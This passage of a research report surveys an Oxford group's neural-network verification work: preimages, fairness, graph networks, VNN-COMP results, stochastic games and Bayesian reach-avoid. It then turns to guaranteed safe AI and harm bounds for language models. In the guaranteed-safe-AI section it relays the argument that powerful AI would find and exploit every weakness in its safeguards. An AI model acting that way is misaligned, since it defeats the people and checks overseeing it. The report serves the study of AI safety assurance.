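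In the toy network, the property "y1 is at most 5" fails for some inputs, since y1 can reach 6. But linear relaxation gave the bound that y1 never exceeds 2·x1 − x2 + 4, so the property holds wherever 2·x1 − x2 is at most 1. That set covers 75% of the input square. Splitting the square at x2 = 0 and relaxing each part again raises the proved share to about 91%, while the true share is about 98%. The group's algorithm does the same in higher dimensions. It describes the safe set as a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides), splits the input region where the most is still missing, and adjusts the slopes of the relaxations to enlarge the result. A user can stop it at any time and keep a valid answer.

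Xiyue Zhang, Benjie Wang, Kwiatkowska and Huan Zhang compared their tool with an exact method in *PREMAP* (2024). On a vehicle-parking task with four possible outputs, the exact method took over 3,100 seconds for each output. PREMAP took 1.1 to 1.2 seconds and found 92% to 96% of the true safe set. A rival tool, Invprop, took about twice as long as PREMAP and found 90% to 92%. Invprop was faster and tighter than PREMAP at the opposite task of enclosing the whole preimage in a slightly larger set.

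A share of a region's volume can be read as the probability of a safe outcome in use only if inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. A proof covering 95% of the volume gives little assurance if real inputs cluster in the other 5%.

### Fairness, language and representations

Some of the same methods apply to properties unrelated to image distortion. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. If two people differ by at most ε under a chosen similarity measure, the model's outputs for them may differ by at most δ. Benussi, Kwiatkowska and colleagues encoded this as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their method computes a guaranteed δ for a trained network, and can also train networks to meet a fairness guarantee. On two standard datasets, Adult and Crime, the guaranteed δ grew as they widened the definition of "similar".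 The method learns the similarity measure from data, and any bias in that measure carries over into the guarantee.

Verification of text classifiers usually starts by replacing words with near-synonyms and checking whether the classification stays the same. Kwiatkowska and Zhang report that standard classifiers are so brittle under such changes that certifying them may be unworkable. Emanuele La Malfa, a doctoral student in the group, and Kwiatkowska also questioned this definition of robustness. They found that models trained to withstand word substitution could still fail on changes of syntax or meaning, such as negation and sarcasm.

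La Malfa and colleagues also worked on explaining models' decisions. Popular tools highlight the words that seem to have driven a decision, but changing the other words may still reverse it. A robust explanation is a set of words that provably keeps the prediction the same however the rest of the text varies within the allowed limits. The team's algorithm finds the smallest such set, and can also make explanations from an existing tool, Anchors, robust by adding as few words as possible.

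The group has tested large language models rather than proved guarantees about them. In a 2025 paper from the project, listed on CORDIS, Pedro Orvalho and Kwiatkowska rewrote programs without changing what they compute, for example by renaming variables, and the models often changed their predictions of a program's output. Another paper by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska describes PyVeritas, a tool that uses a language model to translate Python into C and then runs an established model checker on the C code. The checker's verdict applies to the translation, so it could be wrong for the original program if the language model mistranslated it.

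Many current systems first learn general-purpose representations from unlabelled data, so the robustness of these representations cannot be defined as keeping a correct label unchanged. Aleksandar Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) proposed robustness measures that need no labels, and found that none of the leading representation models they compared was best on every measure.

### When can a robust model be learned at all?

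All these methods examine a network after training, or adjust the training in the hope that the network will pass. Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, Kwiatkowska and James Worrell asked when any learning algorithm could learn robustly from a reasonable number of examples. They studied inputs of n bits, some of which an adversary may flip. If nothing is known about how the inputs are distributed, no non-trivial class of rules is robustly learnable, even against an adversary who can flip only one bit.

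Assumptions about the distribution of inputs help to a limited extent. When every input is equally likely, rules of the form "these particular bits are all 1" are robustly learnable if the adversary flips at most about log n of the n input bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than that. Learning fails against the stronger adversary because a long rule is almost never true on random inputs, so a modest sample reveals little about which bits it names, while the adversary can push ordinary inputs into the rare region where the rule applies. These results concern simple logical rules, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang list their extension to neural networks as an open problem.

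### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies items using their connections, for instance accounts linked by transactions. An attacker can change an item's attributes or add and remove links. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) presents GNNEV, a sound and complete verifier for such attacks. GNNEV first encodes only the last layer, with propagated limits on the values entering it. If no attack can succeed even under those loose limits, the proof is finished. Otherwise, it adds the preceding layer and repeats the check, going back as far as the input if necessary. This saves the most work when the network classifies single items, because each earlier layer brings in many more neighbours.

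GNNEV was the first exact verifier to handle networks that take the maximum or the mean over an item's neighbours, as well as the sum. On fraud data from Amazon, changing only the length of a username, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the classification of 29.1% of the accounts tested with a mean-based network. GNNEV beat the earlier exact tool SCIP-MPNN on most single-item classification tasks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a newer verifier, RobLight, outperforms GNNEV, although RobLight handles only changes to links and cannot produce a certificate for others to check.

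### How the leading verifiers compare

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has run verifiers on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools, none of them from Oxford. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The results for five of the tools were:

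| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors and solved 94% of the problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found most of the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found but little more than a quarter of the proofs, though it also ran without a graphics processor.

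The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, which was also the network in DLV's largest test. Parameter counts can be misleading. An image generator with up to 68 million parameters had only five inputs that could vary, and VGG16 accounted for only 18 problems. The CIFAR-100 networks had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters but 3,072 varying inputs.

Training networks to be provably robust also still reduces their accuracy. Kaulen contributed CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with current methods to be easy to certify. The most certifiable of them classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved 66.04% both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For changes of up to 8/255, the best figures were 57.74% and 35.49%. Across six such networks, about 5% of the 60,000 checks had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

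A verifier's "safe" verdict is not always reliable either. The competition usually has no independent record of the right answers, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks whose robustness they could establish by hand, and used them to find several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming bug in popular verifiers. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs of their "safe" verdicts.

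The strongest general-purpose tools for ordinary robustness proofs now come from other groups. The Oxford group's more distinctive work is on Bayesian networks, preimages and graphs. This work has drawn on the same advances as those tools, and PREMAP co-author Huan Zhang also co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.

### Where the researchers went

Several people who built these methods now do related work at other universities. Xiaowei Huang, who led the DLV paper and left Oxford in 2017, is a professor in the University of Liverpool's Verification Group. Wenjie Ruan, who worked on DeepGO, left in 2019 for a lectureship at Lancaster. Min Wu, who worked on DeepGame, finished her doctorate in 2020 and later joined Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's creators, at Stanford. The three main contributors to the Bayesian work also took academic posts: Matthew Wicker at Imperial College London, Luca Laurenti at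 Delft and Andrea Patane at Trinity College Dublin.

The group has become much smaller. The last research posts that Oxford lists under FUN2MODEL ran to 2025. In 2026 Kwiatkowska's Oxford homepage named one current researcher, Minghao Liu, who worked on GNNEV, and no doctoral students, though such pages are often out of date. Liu's post was part of a separate project on AI in financial services that was due to end that year. Kwiatkowska remains a professor at Oxford and, according to the Royal Society, also holds a chair at the Polish Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computer Science.

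## Autonomous agents and the case for provably safe AI, 2013–2026

A robot makes a long series of decisions, and proving that one of them is safe does little to show that the whole series is safe. If each decision is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, the chance that 1,000 decisions are all safe is only about 37%. In practice, one error also makes the next more likely. A slightly wrong steering angle puts a car in a position that was rare in its network's training data, where the network is more likely to make another error. Sensor readings can also give the car a wrong estimate of where it is, and pedestrians and other drivers react to what it does.

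The group models the agent together with its surroundings and computes a strategy for the combined system. It started by modelling the other agents in those surroundings, because this could be done with stochastic games, which extend the Markov decision processes (MDPs) that PRISM already handled and involve no neural network.

### PRISM-games: opponents and partners

The group released PRISM-games in 2013. Its first version handled turn-based games, in which each state belongs to one player, who picks the action before chance determines the next state. A typical query is

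`<<robot>> Pmax=? [ F goal ]`

which asks for the highest probability of reaching the goal that the robot can guarantee, whatever the other players do. Value iteration works as it does for an MDP, except that it takes the best action in the robot's states and the worst one in its opponents' states.

An early case study examined an algorithm for spreading electricity demand across a small local grid. When power is expensive, a household that wants to run an appliance is supposed to start it only with a certain probability, and otherwise wait. In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), Chen, Forejt and colleagues, including Kwiatkowska and Parker, modelled up to seven households as players in a game. The largest game had more than 6 million states. Because the model allowed households to break the rule, they found that one could gain by starting its appliance at once.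 They proposed letting the grid's manager cancel a job when the cost passes a limit.

Turn-based games are a poor model of players who act at the same moment. Suppose a robot chooses the left or right corridor while an intruder chooses which one to obstruct. The robot's chances of getting through are:

| | Intruder obstructs left | Intruder obstructs right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 0.2 | 1.0 |
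| Robot goes right | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The robot can guarantee only a 0.4 chance if it moves first and the intruder sees its choice, but 0.8 if the intruder moves first. When both choose at once, the robot's best strategy is to go left with probability 1/3, which gives it a 0.6 chance whatever the intruder does. PRISM-games 3.0, released in 2020, handles such concurrent games by solving a table like this in every state at each pass of value iteration.

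Players can share some interests. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway. If both go, they collide and each scores 0. A robot that goes while the other waits scores 1, and a robot that waits scores 0.5. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one such equilibrium, the first robot goes and the second waits. In another, they swap roles. Each of these favours one robot. A third equilibrium, in which each robot tosses its own coin to decide, is fair but gives each only 0.5 on average because they sometimes collide.

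A correlated equilibrium adds a shared signal, such as a traffic light that randomly shows green to one robot and red to the other. Neither robot gains by disobeying the signal, and each scores 0.75 on average. According to CORDIS, PRISM-games can compute both kinds of equilibrium and select among them by social welfare (the highest total score) or by social fairness. Rational robots have no reason to abandon the resulting equilibrium, but a robot with faulty software or a different goal may still do so.

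### Games with neural perception

These games have a finite number of states, whereas a camera-equipped car moves through continuous space and perceives it through a neural network. In an Amsterdam talk, *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, Kwiatkowska (2025) described how the group combines games with continuous space and neural perception in neuro-symbolic games. The network turns the surroundings into one of a finite set of percepts, such as "the car is in grid cell 5". The agent uses the percept and its own local state to choose an action, following explicit rules or a computed strategy. The players' actions and chance then determine the next state.

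A one-dimensional example, invented for this report, shows how the computation works. A car's position x lies between 0 and 2. The network outputs cell A when x is below 1.1 and cell B otherwise, although the true border is at 1. The car moves 0.5 to the right whenever it perceives A, and stops when it perceives B. Perceiving B earns a reward of 1, which shrinks by a tenth for each step of delay.

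1. **Preimages.** The positions that produce percept A are those from 0 up to 1.1, and the rest produce B. These two regions are the starting point. For a ReLU network in more dimensions, the regions are polytopes.
2. **First pass.** Positions in B have the value 1. A car between 0.6 and 1.1 reaches B in one step, so those positions get the value 0.9, and region A splits at 0.6.
3. **Later passes.** Positions between 0.1 and 0.6 get 0.81, and those below 0.1 get 0.729. Region A now consists of three pieces, each with a single value.

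The computation includes the network's mistakes. At x = 1.05 the car is in cell B, but the network outputs A, so in the model the car drives on to 1.55. With two players, the program also solves a small game for each region at every pass.

The group's case study is a car looking for a parking space, with a network that maps its exact position to a grid cell. The largest version in the talk used an 8 × 8 grid and a simple regression model for perception. Kwiatkowska noted that regions keep subdividing as the passes continue, and that the optimal value may have no finite description. She also noted that the method assumes full observability, so the computed strategy may depend on the car's exact position even though the car perceives only its grid cell.

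Partially observable models drop this last assumption. The agent keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and percept. In the example, a car that perceives A and thinks it equally likely to be in the 0.9 piece or the 0.81 piece has an expected value of 0.855. The group's algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the best achievable value and gradually narrows the gap between them. The bounds are valid even if a user stops the algorithm early. The published car-parking example for this harder problem used a 4 × 4 grid.

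In the most realistic of these models, a car approaches a pedestrian at the roadside. A network trained on video predicts whether the pedestrian intends to cross, and the car chooses its acceleration. The pedestrian, who decides whether to cross or turn back, knows everything and tries to cause a crash. No real pedestrian behaves like this, but a strategy that limits the risk against such a pedestrian also limits it against a careless one in the same model. The algorithm requires that the pedestrian can work out what the car believes, so only one side may have incomplete information. The team must also assume that the game has a well-defined value, which is not always true.

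### Learned dynamics and statistical guarantees

In all these models, a person specifies how the surroundings respond to an action. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), by Wicker, Kwiatkowska and four co-authors, addresses systems whose equations of motion are unknown. A Bayesian neural network learns them from recorded data, and the task is to find the probability that a controller reaches a goal while avoiding hazards.

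The computation runs backwards from the goal. It divides the state space into cells and gives the goal a value of 1 and the hazards 0. For each remaining cell, it looks for boxes of network weights that provably carry every point of the cell into cells that already have a value. Suppose boxes with total probability 0.9 lead from cell C to the goal, and others with probability 0.05 lead to a cell whose value is 0.8. The bound for C is then 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.94, because the undecided 0.05 counts as failure. If cell D leads to C with probability at least 0.9, the bound for D is 0.9 × 0.94 = 0.846. The bounds shrink with each step, even if the controller is very safe.

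The team also synthesised controllers that maximise this bound. Compared with controllers learned purely from data, these more than quadrupled the number of states with a guarantee on the team's hardest benchmark, and more than tripled the average guaranteed probability. Like the group's other Bayesian guarantees, these guarantees hold only for the learned model.

End-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands, is too complex for such bounds. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran Bayesian controllers in a driving simulator and estimated the probability that the car stays safe for a fixed time. By a standard inequality, about 740 independent runs are enough to put the estimate within 5 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence.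 This guarantee is weaker than a proof because the estimate can be wrong by chance, and it applies only to the simulated scenario. The controller's uncertainty was also a useful signal for avoiding collisions. In an earlier study, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Yarin Gal had used uncertainty to predict crashes up to five seconds in advance.

The group has combined planning with conformal prediction for robots that move among people. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to draw a region around each forecast of a pedestrian's position, and this region should contain the true position with a chosen probability. A "shield" then blocks actions that would make the robot unsafe. The group also modelled people's trust in robots and let a robot's plans take it into account. To study trust, volunteers played the trust game against a bot whose decisions came from the group's cognitive model,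 according to CORDIS. In the standard game, one player sends money to another, the amount grows before it arrives, and the recipient decides how much to give back.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The Oxford group's methods have the same structure on a much smaller scale:

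| Component | Form in the group's work | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Markov chain, MDP, game or learned Bayesian network | A person writes it, or a program fits it to data |
| Safety specification | Temporal-logic formula, reach-avoid goal or robustness region | A person chooses it |
| Verifier | PRISM, PRISM-games, bound propagation and preimage tools | The group supplies it |

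The group has therefore contributed most to the verifier. It has also shown how to write the other two components for particular systems, but its proofs take both as given.

The two efforts have few direct links. Kwiatkowska did not co-write the 2024 proposal, but Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett did. Abate is an Oxford colleague who co-wrote the reach-avoid paper, and Barrett was on the Reluplex team.

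The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme on similar lines, Safeguarded AI, since mid-2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. Programme director Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that the programme changed course because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and AI had advanced faster than expected. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to train AI models and moved its £18 million to tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to end in 2027.

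The new thesis still calls for world models with random behaviour and specifications in probabilistic temporal logic. PRISM has used both for over 20 years. The thesis's reading list includes work by Abate and by Daniel Kroening, with whom the group built DeepConcolic, but nothing by Kwiatkowska. In her 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska acknowledged funding from the ERC and several other programmes, but not from ARIA.

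### Can anyone write the world model?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody may be able to supply the world model and the specification for a general-purpose system. The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposal aims to go far beyond the models that structural engineers use for bridges. An engineer can list the forces on a bridge, but a comparable model for an AI that advises millions of people would have to predict what they do with the advice, and the specification would have to define "harm" in mathematical terms. Another essay, *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, notes that a correctness proof shows that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

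Steve Omohundro, a long-standing advocate of proofs, has responded to such criticism by arguing that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He argues that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness, so any approach that works against it must use formal methods. This is a good reason to want proofs, but it does not show that anyone can write the world model.

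A more practical reply is to verify the systems around an AI instead of its effects on the whole world. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark, considers a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus and pays a laboratory to make its DNA. Provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack without any proof about the AI. This approach needs a far smaller world model, though someone still has to specify which DNA is dangerous.

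Much of the recent progress has been of this kind, and AI has done a large part of the work. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that in October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keystone, an ARIA-funded project, is building software for running language models with machine-checked guarantees, such as that one customer's queries stay separate from another's. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the reasoning behind ARIA's funding call: "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". A proof checker can reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, but people still need to check that the theorem expresses the property they meant to prove.

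### Proofs about language models and agents

Guarantees about the behaviour of language models themselves are much more limited. The obvious approach is to sample answers. If 1,000 answers to a prompt include no harmful one, the probability of a harmful answer is below about 0.53% at the 99% confidence level. A rate below that limit could still mean thousands of harmful answers if a million people send the same prompt.

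*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues including Abate, gives a method for computing a lower bound on the probability that a language model produces a harmful answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The algorithm steers the search towards branches that look likely to turn harmful. If it finds one harmful branch with probability 0.0002 and a separate one with probability 0.0001, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 0.0003. This bound holds with certainty even if the steering is poor, because any harmful branch the search misses can only add to the total.

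Nazeri and colleagues obtained lower bounds on harm that were above zero for current models. Such a bound can prove that a model is unsafe for a given prompt, but not that it is safe. Each result covers one fixed prompt and depends on a separate judge, human or automatic, to decide which answers are harmful.

Probabilistic model checking can also be used on language models that act as agents, if their task is small enough. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) takes a task written as an MDP in PRISM's language. It describes each state to the language model in words, reads an action from the reply, and builds a Markov chain from only the states that the chosen actions can lead to. The model checker Storm can then analyse this chain exactly. In one task, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes,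 and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

The method needs no access to the model's weights, so it can be used on a network of any size, but it requires a query for each state. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always gave the same reply, and the agent had no memory of earlier steps. The small open models they tested generally did worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method does not apply to an assistant that browses the web or edits a company's code, because nobody has written down its history and environment as an MDP.

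Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's stated preferences, so someone who wants to steer the model can gain by misreporting theirs. Kleine Buening, Kwiatkowska and two co-authors designed an algorithm that leaves people little to gain from misreporting. The policy it learns approaches the best one as the numbers of people and samples grow.

### When Kwiatkowska would trust AI

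In the 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska said that high-stakes applications need provable guarantees, and that adoption of certification was lagging as models grew more complex. But she did not present a proof as sufficient grounds for trust. She called for processes that combine verification with validation and wider safety assurance, and for methods that handle meaningful changes to an input instead of changes to its pixels. She also thought it too strict to demand that no adversarial examples exist, and preferred models that can answer "don't know".

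Kwiatkowska expected AI systems to act mainly as assistants, with people involved in the decisions. But human involvement is not a complete safeguard. CORDIS lists a 2025 paper she co-wrote, titled *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences*.
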